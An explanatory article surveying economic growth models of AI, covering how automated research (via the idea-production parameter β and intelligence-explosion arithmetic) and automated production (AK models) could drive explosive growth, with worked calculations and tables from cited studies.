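# How fast could AI make the economy grow? Models of automated research and models of physical manufacturing limits

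## How growth models treat capital, labour and ideas

Economic growth is the increase in the goods and services an economy produces, usually measured as the yearly change in gross domestic product (GDP) after removing inflation. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts US growth at roughly 2 percent a year for the past 150 years and thinks AI could well speed it up. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, treat 4 to 5 percent a year as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and they quote people in the AI industry whose estimates range from 10 to 100 percent. Much of that gap comes from differences in how people model machines, workers and ideas.

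### Capital and its diminishing returns

A production function is an equation that gives an economy's output for any combination of inputs. The textbook version has two inputs. One is labour (L), and the other is the capital stock (K): the machines, buildings, vehicles, computers and power lines that people have built in order to produce other things. A common form, the Cobb–Douglas function, is

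Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, A is the level of technology and α is a number between 0 and 1. If firms pay for each input according to what it adds to output, α equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, put that share at about a third across the developed world, with little change over time.

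Doubling both inputs doubles output, since a second factory with a second workforce makes as much as the first. Doubling only the machines raises output by just 26 percent when α is a third. The next doubling raises output by another 26 percent but takes twice as many new machines. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital.

Robert Solow and Trevor Swan built a theory of growth on this fact in 1956. In their model people invest a fixed share of output (s) in new capital each year, while a fixed share of the existing stock (δ) wears out, which is depreciation:

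yearly change in K = sY − δK

When the capital stock is small, investment exceeds depreciation and the stock grows. Depreciation then rises in proportion to the stock, but output and investment rise more slowly, until all investment goes to replacing worn-out equipment. Suppose a country with a fixed workforce and fixed technology invests 20 percent of its output, and 5 percent of its capital wears out each year. Growth stops once the capital stock equals four years of output. If the country then doubles its investment rate to 40 percent, capital rises to eight years of output and output per worker rises by 41 percent before growth stops again.

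Lasting growth in this model therefore has to come from A, which economists call total factor productivity (TFP). TFP is how much an economy produces from a given quantity of capital and labour. Economists measure its growth by subtracting from output growth whatever they can attribute to the inputs. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, does this for the United States since the 1950s. Of roughly 2 percent yearly growth in GDP per person, he attributes 0.5 points to more schooling, 0.2 points to a larger share of people in work and 1.3 points to TFP. He attributes none to capital, even though Americans have far more machines than they had in 1950. The capital stock grew in step with output, and Jones counts the extra machines that better technology led firms to buy as part of technology's contribution.

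Progress can also be either disembodied or capital-embodied. Disembodied progress raises the output of existing equipment and workers. Once someone has written a spreadsheet program, to use Jones's example, a million workers can run it on computers they already own. Capital-embodied progress takes effect only through new equipment, so a faster chip doesn't raise an office's output until the office buys a computer that contains it.

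### Ideas and the people who find them

Solow's model has technology rising for reasons outside the model. Later economists, Paul Romer above all, explained it as the product of research. Romer's starting point was that ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same one at once. An idea production function relates the growth of technology to the effort that goes into finding ideas. Jones writes it, leaving out a constant, as

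growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

Here R is research effort, roughly the number of researchers. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is below one, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of discovery. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If λ is one, a permanent 1 percent increase in research effort eventually raises the level of technology by 1/β percent. Much of the AI debate is about the size of 1/β, which is called the "return to research".

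Many growth models set β at zero, which lets a fixed number of researchers keep technology growing at a fixed rate forever. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) tested that assumption in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They measured US research effort by dividing spending on research and other intellectual products by the wages of highly educated workers. Effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, yet TFP growth was flat or falling, so growth per unit of research effort fell by a factor of 41. It also fell almost everywhere else they looked, including in research on seed yields, cancer treatment and heart disease, and at more than 85 percent of the firms in their sample. Doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

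Jones estimates β from these records, assuming λ is one. He gets about 3 for the whole economy, 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans, and only 0.2 for chips. At a β of 3, each doubling of technology multiplies by eight the research effort needed to keep up the same growth rate. At a β of 0.2, each doubling raises the required effort by 15 percent. Chip research still had to grow 18-fold because density doubled about twenty times. Much of the dispute over whether automating AI research would make growth explode is about which of these values applies to that research.

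If β is positive and the number of researchers stops growing, technology still improves, but more and more slowly. With β at 3, growth of 1 percent a year would fall to half a percent after 33 years and keep falling. Research effort would have to grow by 3 percent a year to keep technology growing at 1 percent. In models of this kind, which economists call semi-endogenous, research explains growth, but steady growth requires a growing supply of researchers, and the number of human researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever.

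Jones attributes only 0.3 percentage points of the 2 percent growth rate to population growth. More than 80 percent of postwar growth, by his estimate, came from changes that have a natural limit, such as longer schooling, a rising share of people in research and better matching of talent to jobs. Without a new source of research effort, his framework implies that growth will slow. AI could be such a source because people can manufacture more of it.

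Trammell and Korinek (2023) observe in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that the historical data determine the ratio of λ to β but not each value separately. The same data could arise if ideas were no harder to find than before but extra researchers added almost nothing, for instance because experiments have to run one after another. In that case, even a huge number of AI researchers could raise growth only to a fixed ceiling.

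### Substitution and the task view of work

How far machines can raise output without more people depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to workers, firms use σ percent more machines per worker. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because nobody wants extra left shoes, however cheap they are. The Cobb–Douglas function has an elasticity of one.

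When the elasticity of substitution is below one, an input that becomes plentiful gets so much cheaper that people spend a smaller share of their money on it, as happened with food. When the elasticity is above one, the share rises. Trammell and Korinek's earlier survey gives the example of factory goods displacing handmade ones.

The 2023 version puts today's elasticity between capital and labour as a whole at one or less. If it is below one, adding capital alone raises output less than in the Cobb–Douglas case. With an elasticity of one half and capital initially earning a third of income, an unlimited supply of machines for the same workers would raise output by at most half. If AI pushed the elasticity permanently above one, this ceiling would disappear, and accumulating machines could sustain growth with no extra workers and no new ideas.

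Economists who study automation usually describe production as a set of tasks. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) builds on a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira in which people do some tasks, machines do the rest, and automation moves tasks from people to machines. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, production follows the Cobb–Douglas function above, and α is the share of tasks that machines do.

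That gives automation a direct effect on growth. In the long run, output per person grows at the growth rate of A, divided by (1 − α), because better technology raises output, some of the extra output becomes new machines, and those machines raise output again. If A grows at 1 percent a year, output per person grows at 1.5 percent when machines do a third of the tasks, 3 percent when they do two thirds, and 10 percent when they do nine tenths. If machines did everything, capital would no longer have diminishing returns, which economists call an AK model.

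People have been automating work for two centuries, yet for most of the twentieth century neither growth nor capital's share of income showed the steady rise that this simple version predicts. One explanation is that people invent new tasks about as fast as they automate old ones. Aghion and colleagues explore another, in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, so that every task is essential. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Growth settles near 2 percent and capital's share near a third, even though machines end up doing almost every task. Automated goods become cheap and take up less of total spending, while the same number of workers are concentrated in fewer and fewer tasks. Growth can therefore stay steady through a long period of extensive automation, and we can infer little from it about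 what would happen if machines took over the last human tasks too.

### Shapes and speeds of acceleration

People who write about AI use "takeoff" to mean a shift from the historical pace of growth to a much faster one. The term covers paths with very different long-run consequences.

The mildest effect is a one-off rise in the level of output, like the 41 percent gain from extra investment in the Solow example. Growth is faster while the gain arrives, then returns to its old rate. Until then, a level gain can be hard to tell from a larger effect. For example, a 20 percent rise spread over ten years adds about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth during that decade.

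Growth can also move to a higher rate and stay there, as it did with the Industrial Revolution. According to Trammell and Korinek, world growth rose from near zero to somewhat over 2 percent a year.

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises so fast that the equation gives infinite output on a finite date. If an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size and starts at 2 percent a year, output doubles after 25 years, again after another 12.5 years, and again after just over six more. All the remaining doublings happen before year 50. Aghion and colleagues call this a "Type II" growth explosion. In their less extreme "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on every date. Nobody expects infinite output, and Trammell and Korinek treat such equations as describing a period that ends when land, energy or some other input runs short.

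"Explosive growth" here means output growing by 20 to 30 percent a year or more, at least about ten times the recent pace of rich countries, whether or not the growth is hyperbolic. Some papers use the phrase only for hyperbolic growth.

The doubling time is 0.69 divided by the continuous growth rate. For growth that compounds once a year it works out as follows.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after 15 years (today = 1) |
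|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.35 |
| 5% | 14 years | 2.1 |
| 15% | 5 years | 8.1 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 |
| 100% | 1 year | 32,768 |

Moll and Imas recommend starting from the last column. They suspect most people would consider being twice as rich in 15 years a lot, yet it takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year. At 16.6 percent a year, output grows tenfold in 15 years and a hundredfold in 30. This is a good check on casual forecasts, but a model is not wrong just because it produces a large number in that column.

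*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes physical expansion, meaning growth in manufactured goods, buildings and infrastructure, from GDP growth, which is hard to measure when many new kinds of product appear. A forecast that physical output will double every year is therefore different from a forecast of 100 percent GDP growth.

### Two feedback loops

Sustained acceleration requires a loop in which output feeds back into further growth. In the idea loop, better technology increases research effort, for example by making AI researchers cheaper or more capable, and the extra effort improves technology further. This loop speeds up only if the extra effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the machine loop, robots and factories produce more robots and factories, along with the mines, chips and power plants they require. This loop can run on existing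 designs, and its speed depends on how quickly a set of machines can copy itself.

The main views differ over which loop matters and how soon it could run. Some researchers emphasise ideas. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can reach a singularity despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that the machine loop would start later and run more slowly than the ideas loop, because cognitive tasks are easier to automate than physical ones. Trammell and Korinek emphasise machines, concluding that automating production would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, while automating research alone might not. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that physical output could double roughly every year even without new technology. Economists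 who stress capital-embodied progress object that many ideas raise output only as fast as firms install new equipment. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, expect weak links, the essential tasks that improve slowly, to hold back growth even as automation spreads.

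## The case that automating research makes growth explode

### Good's argument

In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good published an article about the first "ultraintelligent machine", meaning one that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

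His argument assumes that each AI can build a better one, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out. AI researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement. Repetition alone doesn't produce an explosion, though. If each generation takes twice as long to design as the last, AI keeps improving but progress slows down. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, similarly cautions that when gains last only a few generations, a larger improvement in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next one arrive sooner.

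Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the difference with a fixed stock of computer chips that can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two researchers. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows because each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, while the number of researchers only doubles.

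Now suppose the work grows by only half each time, from two papers to three and then to four and a half. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1 month, and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, so any number of doublings fits within eight months. If the work instead exactly doubles each time, efficiency keeps doubling every two months.

### One technology that improves itself

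The same reasoning works with the idea production function. Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research AI can do on a fixed stock of chips. Ignoring duplicated work (so λ is one), software improves according to

growth rate of S = constant × R × S^(−β)

While people do the research, the effort R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research effort, so R is proportional to S. If we put S in place of R, and count software quality as 1 on the day AI takes over, we get

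growth rate of S = g × S^(1−β)

where g is the growth rate on that day. When β is below one, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as software improves, which makes growth hyperbolic. When β is exactly one, the growth rate stays at g and software improves exponentially. When β is above one, the growth rate falls as software improves, although software never stops getting better. Duplicated work moves the dividing line: if λ is below one, growth is hyperbolic only when β is below λ.

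For β below one, the solution is

S = [1 − (1−β) × g × t]^(−1/(1−β))

with t in years. The square bracket shrinks to zero, and S goes to infinity, when t reaches

1 / ((1−β) × g)

With an initial growth rate of 1 a year, the first doubling takes roughly eight months, and the singularity comes after two years if β is 0.5 and after five years if β is 0.8. The table gives the time from the day AI takes over the research until software is a given number of times better.

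| β | 10 times better | 100 times | 1,000 times | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 1.8 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |
| 0.8 | 1.8 years | 3.0 years | 3.7 years | 5 years |
| 1 | 2.3 years | 4.6 years | 6.9 years | never |
| 1.5 | 4.3 years | 18 years | 61 years | never |

The first tenfold improvement takes almost as long at a β of 0.8 as at a β of 1, even though only the path at 0.8 explodes. An observer would have trouble telling the two paths apart in the first year or two. Progress can also start fast and then slow down. In one Forethought example, β is about 1.4 and the first doubling takes one month. Each doubling then takes 35 percent longer than the last, yet software still becomes about 30 times better within the first year. With β at about a third, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last, so a first doubling of one month leads to doublings of 19 days,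 12 days and less than 8 days. Forethought expects physical limits to stop this acceleration eventually but doesn't know how far off they are.

An initial rate of 1 a year is close to the recent pace of progress in language-model software, so the table assumes that progress doesn't jump when AI takes over. Forethought thinks it would. Training an AI model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, and Forethought estimated in 2025 that the chips that trained a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies. It roughly estimates that automating research could cut the doubling time of software from about six months to one or two. With β at 0.5, the singularity would then arrive in three to six months instead of two years. But the first systems able to do all of the research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thinking.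 Ten million copies would then do only as much as a few thousand people until the software became more efficient.

Another argument for fast progress doesn't require β to be below one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that global research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, and estimates that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of people. Once AI supplies about as much research as people do, combined effort would grow at roughly AI's rate. If β is 3, research effort growing by 30 percent a year would support technology growth of 10 percent a year, enough to fit roughly a century of progress into a decade. Unlike the hyperbolic path, where progress itself generates the extra research effort, this path requires someone to keep supplying more AI, including more chips to run it on.

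### From research to the whole economy

Better AI software doesn't necessarily mean more output. Aghion and colleagues worked out which assumptions about production and research lead to ever-faster growth in output.

In one case that Aghion and colleagues study, machines do every task in producing goods, while technology improves at a steady rate for other reasons. Growth then speeds up without limit, which is a Type I explosion. If machines do every task in research, the result can be stronger, even though people still produce the goods. Better ideas raise output, some of the output becomes machines, and the machines find more ideas. Aghion and colleagues prove that this loop reaches infinite output on a finite date, a Type II explosion, whenever β is below one. In a simplified version, where technology itself takes the place of machines, the formula for the date is the same as the one above.

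An explosion doesn't require full automation if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. Suppose machines do a share α of production tasks and a share f of research tasks, and that a 1 percent improvement in technology directly raises output by m percent. Aghion and colleagues show that growth reaches a singularity if

[m / (1−α)] × [f / β] > 1

The first bracket is the percentage by which output and the stock of machines both eventually rise when technology improves by 1 percent. The second is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when the stock of machines grows by 1 percent. If the product of the two brackets is above one, a small improvement in technology adds enough machines to produce a further, larger improvement. In their example, machines do half of all tasks in both production and research, and β is one half. The singularity occurs if m is above one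 half.

The condition is much harder to meet with a β of about 3, the estimate for the US economy as a whole. If m is one and machines do a third of production tasks, automating all research gives 1.5 × 0.33, or about 0.5, which falls well short. To meet the condition, machines would also have to do more than two thirds of production tasks. This is consistent with Trammell and Korinek's doubt that automating research would be enough by itself.

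When the elasticity is below one, automating part of research is not enough to make growth explode for any β above zero, because the remaining human tasks limit overall progress. A single wave of automation raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. Continual automation does raise long-run growth, because a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

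Aghion and colleagues also consider an AI that improves itself until its ability at cognitive tasks explodes, while physical tasks remain essential to production. Output then explodes only if the AI can also speed up innovation in physical tasks enough. It might not, because natural laws limit some processes however clever the designer is. Thermodynamics, for example, limits the efficiency of power plants.

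Aghion and colleagues discuss why ideas get harder to find, which helps in judging β. One reason is that researchers must learn more and more to reach the frontier of their field. An AI that can take in far more of the literature than any person might escape that problem. Another reason is that earlier researchers have already found the easy ideas, which the paper compares to fishing out a pond. AI may be better at finding the ideas that remain, but it doesn't add to them. The β measured on human researchers could therefore be too high for AI, though nobody knows by how much.

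### A network of software, chips, research and output

Using a single β for the whole economy ignores large differences between technologies, since chips have been much easier to improve than most things. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. An earlier set of slides, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025), gives the equations for software, hardware quality, general research and the production of goods.

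AI in this model is a workforce that people can build. Its size is the quality of AI software multiplied by the amount of computing power:

AI workforce = S × C

Computing power C grows when the economy spends output on chips. The same spending buys more of it as hardware quality improves. Each sector combines people and AI according to

effective labour = people^(1−f) × (AI workforce)^f

where f is the share of the sector's human tasks that AI has taken over. Software, hardware quality and general technology each follow an idea production function with its own β. Output comes from general technology, effective labour and ordinary capital, and labour's share of income is 60 percent.

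This economy has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, AI does research that improves software and chips. These improvements enlarge the AI workforce, which then does more research. In the economic loop, AI raises output, and the economy spends some of the increase on more chips. General research belongs to both loops, because better technology throughout the economy raises the output that pays for computing.

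For a network of this kind, Davidson and colleagues collect the exponents that link the sectors into a matrix. Growth explodes if the matrix has an eigenvalue above one, which roughly means that a round of feedback returns more than went into it. With the four sectors above, and combining λ and β into a single β for each technology, the condition becomes

f_software / β_software + f_hardware / β_hardware + f_goods + f_general / (0.6 × β_general) > 1

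To see where the terms come from, imagine that the AI workforce grows by 1 percent.

- **Software research.** Research effort rises by f_software percent. Software eventually improves by that amount divided by β_software, and the AI workforce grows in the same proportion.
- **Hardware research.** The same reasoning applies to chip quality. Better chips give more computing power for each dollar, so the AI workforce grows by f_hardware / β_hardware percent.
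- **Goods production.** Effective labour rises by f_goods percent. Output at first rises by 60 percent of that, but the extra output also pays for more ordinary capital, which raises output further until it is up by the full f_goods percent. Spending on chips rises in proportion.
- **General research.** Technology improves by f_general / β_general percent. Extra capital again magnifies the effect on output, this time dividing it by 0.6, and spending on chips rises with output.

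If these additions total more than 1 percent, the original increase in the AI workforce leads to a larger one, and growth is explosive. If AI automates nothing, every term is zero.

Davidson and colleagues take β to be about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for technology in general. With those values the condition is

f_software + 5 × f_hardware + f_goods + 0.54 × f_general > 1

The thresholds follow by simple division.

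| Tasks that AI takes over | Sum at full automation | Share needed for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| The same share in all four sectors | 7.54 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 | 100%, exactly at the threshold |
| General research only | 0.54 | not reachable |

Chip research has the largest effect on these results. Automating a given share of it adds five times as much to the sum as automating the same share of software research or goods production, and more than nine times as much as automating general research. If the β for chips were 1 instead of 0.2, the threshold for equal automation everywhere would rise from 13 to 28 percent. The value of 0.2 is based on half a century of progress in packing transistors onto chips, so the result assumes that chip designers, human or AI, will keep finding improvements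 about as readily as they did over that period.

The slides take their question from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which argues that automating AI research is "enough" to start intense feedback loops. If AI research means only software, the calibrated condition makes this claim very sensitive to β. At a β of exactly 1, fully automating software research gives steady exponential growth in software. Growth becomes explosive if β is slightly lower and fades if it is slightly higher. Automating other research adds to the sum, and chips have such a large weight that automating even a little chip research adds a lot. With software research fully automated, automating 5 percent of hardware research would bring the sum to 1.25.

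Growth also rises well before the economy reaches the threshold. In a later column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that automating 8 percent of tasks in every sector would double the long-run growth rate, compared with the 13 percent that would make growth explosive. Feedback accumulates over repeated rounds. If each round is half the size of the previous one, the total is twice the initial push. If each is nine tenths the size, the total is ten times the push, and if each is as large as the previous one, the total has no limit. The last few percentage points of automation before the threshold therefore raise growth much more than the first few.

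Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that thirteen percent is surprisingly low. It is also hard to reconcile with history, since computers took over many tasks in offices and laboratories, including much of circuit layout, without making growth explode. The low threshold depends heavily on the assumption that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, which keeps the remaining human tasks from becoming severe bottlenecks. Without that assumption, an explosion depends on AI taking over new tasks fast enough.

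### The six-year simulation

We can use the condition to work out whether growth explodes, but not when, because the sum depends on the size of each feedback and not on how long a round of research or investment takes. Davidson and colleagues say that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to reach its singularity. In the formula for a single technology, with an initial growth rate of 1 a year, the singularity arrives after two years if β is 0.5 and after a hundred years if β is 0.99.

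Davidson and colleagues estimated the timing with a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in the other sectors, and output reaches a singularity within six years. Software contributes 1 to the sum in the condition and the other three sectors together contribute 0.33, for a total of 1.33, which is above the threshold.

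The result that growth explodes is fairly robust to the value of β for software. With 5 percent of research automated in the other sectors, the sum stays above one until the software β reaches about 1.5, although a higher β would delay the explosion. Three quarters of the other sectors' contribution comes from automating 5 percent of chip research. If the hardware β were 1, the sum would fall to 1.13. Growth would still explode, but the sum would be closer to the range where a singularity can take much longer.

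Davidson and colleagues call the simulation an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calculation. It leaves out much that could slow the process, including bottlenecks from human tasks. They also say that physical limits on building computing power will affect whether an explosion happens and how fast. The six years start when AI does all software research, so they don't include the time needed to get there.

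### How firm are the estimates of β?

The estimates for chips and for the whole economy come from long records of research spending and results. The software estimate is newer and less certain, and the knife-edge result depends on it. In their slides, Davidson and colleagues took two figures from *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). The return to research, 1/β, was 0.825 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.3 for other software. The corresponding values of β, 1.2 and 0.8, lie on opposite sides of the dividing line. "About 1" is a reasonable middle value, but these data don't show that software is near the knife-edge.

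Forethought, the research group where Davidson works, gathered a wider set of estimates from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. Each estimate compares how fast software efficiency grows in a field with how fast research effort grows there.

| Field | Return to research (1/β) | β |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) | 0.7 (range 0.4 to 1.25) |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.6 |
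| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.25 |

Most of the central estimates imply a β below one, and Forethought concludes that the feedback loop is probably strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. But it considers image recognition the most relevant field in the table, and the range for that field includes both explosive and fading growth. That range covers 90 percent of the probability in Epoch AI's analysis and doesn't allow for the chance that the number of researchers is a poor measure of effort.

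The image-recognition figures also measure the computing needed to train a system, but the number of AI researchers that a stock of chips can run depends on the computing each copy uses. Forethought expects both kinds of efficiency to improve at broadly similar rates. It adds that developers can use the computing saved in training to build larger and more capable systems, which makes an explosion more likely than the efficiency figures alone imply.

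Language models are closer to the systems that would do the research. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate the return for language models in two ways. When they measure research effort by the number of published papers, the central estimate is above one and higher than for image recognition or reinforcement learning, but the uncertainty is again very large.

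Their other estimate uses data from OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. Spending on computing grew at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year and staff at 0.85. They give computing two thirds of the weight because it took up about two thirds of research spending. The combined research input therefore grew at about 1.15 a year. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, so language models needed about a third as much training computation as the year before for the same performance. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives a return of about 0.96, or a β of 1.05. This is very close to the threshold of 1, and small changes in any of the inputs would move it to either side.

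The measure of effort could easily be wrong. Counting only language research leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind most language models, uses "residual connections", a technique that owes a lot to work on image recognition. Counting only the staff and chips at one company leaves out the academic research it draws on. Ho and Whitfill think academic effort has probably grown more slowly than company effort. If so, including it would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise the estimated return.

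The measure of results is no better. Ho and Whitfill have only an average rate of software progress over several years, so they must assume it was constant, although models that reason at length before answering may have sped up progress. They also point out that some of the apparent progress in software may come from better training data, which would make a software explosion less likely if AI couldn't produce better data by itself.

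Even with a precise value of β, the equation might not hold for automated AI research. Economists developed it for research inputs that grow by a few percent a year, but automation could increase them by several orders of magnitude in a few years. Taken literally, the equation implies that enough researchers could make nearly unlimited progress in five minutes, whereas in reality some discoveries have to wait for others. Ho and Whitfill also calculate that allowing for a shortage of computing power for experiments would cut their estimates of the returns by about two-thirds, putting all of them below one.

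Most of these models treat better AI as a larger number of equally able researchers, but Good was writing about machines that become more intelligent. Unlimited copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely write coherent text, would contribute almost nothing to AI research, while a single system with an unusually good sense of which experiment to run might contribute a great deal. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore defines separate returns for efficiency and capability, and derives from them a "binding" return that must exceed one for an explosion. Nearly all the measured values of β describe efficiency. Ho and Whitfill see two opposing effects from including capability. Greater intelligence may be far more useful in research than extra copies, which would strengthen the feedback, but intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than efficiency,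 which would weaken it.

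## The case that automating production is enough

Growth could take off even without automated research, because robots and factories can build more of themselves from existing designs. On this view, automated research may make the takeoff start sooner or go faster.

### Growth when machines do all the work

Capital has diminishing returns in Solow's model because the number of workers stays the same. If machines can replace the workers too, doubling the capital stock doubles output. This is the AK model:

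Y = A × K

Here A stands for the yearly output from each unit of capital. As before, people invest a share s of output and a share δ of the capital wears out:

yearly change in K = sAK − δK

Dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital, and output grows at the same rate:

growth rate = sA − δ

Nothing in this formula shrinks as the capital stock gets larger, so growth doesn't slow down.

Suppose capital is worth three years of output, which makes A one third, and 5 percent of it wears out each year. If people invest 25 percent of output, new capital each year equals 8.3 percent of the existing stock. After depreciation, the economy grows by 3.3 percent a year. If people invested all output, it would grow by 28 percent a year.

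| Value of capital | 25% of output saved | 50% saved | 100% saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years of output | 1.3% | 7.5% | 20% |
| 3 years | 3.3% | 12% | 28% |
| 1.5 years | 12% | 28% | 62% |
| 1 year | 20% | 45% | 95% |

Epoch AI puts the world's capital at about $450 trillion, or roughly four years of output, so removing labour as a limit doesn't guarantee explosive growth. Growth would then depend on saving and on how much capital is needed to produce a year's output. This capital requirement has a large effect because depreciation uses up the same share of capital each year, however productive the machines are. Halving the requirement from three years of output to a year and a half more than triples growth.

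Trammell and Korinek describe A as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. Growth accelerates if A keeps rising, but even complete automation has a modest effect if A is low. RAND, a US research organisation, simulated one economy in which AI only assists people and another in which it can replace every worker. On average, replacement added 3.8 percentage points to yearly GDP growth, which is large by historical standards but far from explosive.

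This loop can run even if people still do some of the work. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines build machines unaided, but making consumer goods still requires people. Suppose the workforce is fixed, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in consumer goods is one, and capital earns a third of the income in that sector. Consumption then grows a third as fast as capital, so capital growth of 30 percent a year would bring consumption growth of 10 percent. If the elasticity were below one, the supply of labour would continue to limit consumption.

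### Production compared with research

Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would greatly raise growth, provided that people save a reasonable share of their income and machines do not copy themselves very slowly. Automating research alone would do much less at the economy-wide β of 3. If the population grew by 1 percent a year and people still produced the goods, automating research would raise the long-run growth of technology only from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

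A rapid rise in spending on automated research could still cause a surge of discovery along the way. Trammell and Korinek point out that this surge might last long enough to produce the machines that automate everything else. Research could then start a takeoff that automated production sustains.

Production could also become automated without any sudden advance in AI. If someone can build a machine that does all human work, however expensive, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying. This argument implies that today's high robot prices are not a permanent barrier, but it doesn't establish when automation would happen.

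Land and other natural resources could still limit growth, because nobody can manufacture more land. According to Trammell and Korinek, natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income. If that share stayed at 5 percent after automation, capital would earn the other 95 percent, and growth would eventually stop without better technology, as in Solow's model. But under the long-run formula from the task model, which still applies, technology growth of 1 percent a year would support output growth of 20 percent a year. This result depends on the resource share staying small, and Trammell and Korinek expect that it could eventually rise, slowing growth, if machines became very abundant and nobody found ways to use resources more efficiently.

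### From fast growth to accelerating growth

An AK economy with fixed technology grows at a constant rate. Growth accelerates when output rises by a larger proportion than inputs, which economists call increasing returns to scale. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) uses this idea to explain why world growth sped up over the past 10,000 years. Higher output supported more people, more people found more ideas, and better ideas raised output again. This loop weakened once richer families began to have fewer children. AI workers could restore it because people can use output to make more of them.

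Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, made an early and broad review of the arguments, with three for explosive growth and nine against. Their first argument in favour is increasing returns. If machines can do all the work, including research, growth is hyperbolic when

(return to research) + (exponent on capital) > 1

The exponent on capital is the percentage by which output rises when capital grows by 1 percent and technology stays the same. Growth accelerates if this exponent and the return to research add up to more than one. In an AK economy the exponent is one, so any positive return to research is enough. With a return of 0.32, from the work of Bloom and colleagues, doubling both capital and research spending would eventually multiply output by 2.5, and growth would still accelerate with an exponent as low as 0.69. Aghion and colleagues derived the same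 condition for an economy with fully automated research, but automating production raises the exponent on capital far above today's value of about a third.

Their second argument needs no new ideas at all. It treats AI systems as workers that companies can build, and asks how cheap they would have to be for output to grow by 30 percent a year. With US figures for workers and capital, the answer is

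cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

At a saving rate of 20 percent the limit is about $15,000, and at 40 percent it is about $40,000. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the actual cost at $15,000 by dividing a rough figure for the computation in a human brain by the computation a dollar of hardware could do in a year. They assumed the software would be as efficient as the brain. They also found that a delay of a few years between investing in an AI system and having it work would reduce growth only slightly.

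In the AK formula, 30 percent growth with a 20 percent saving rate implies that the capital stock is worth only eight months of output. The ratio is this low because AI workers have very little equipment. In these figures, American workers have about $424,000 of capital each, while each $15,000 AI worker has about $6,400 in the fastest-growing mix. This result depends on assuming that the elasticity of substitution between workers and equipment is one, even for such a large change. If AI workers needed as much equipment as people do, their own cost would hardly matter and growth would fall to single digits.

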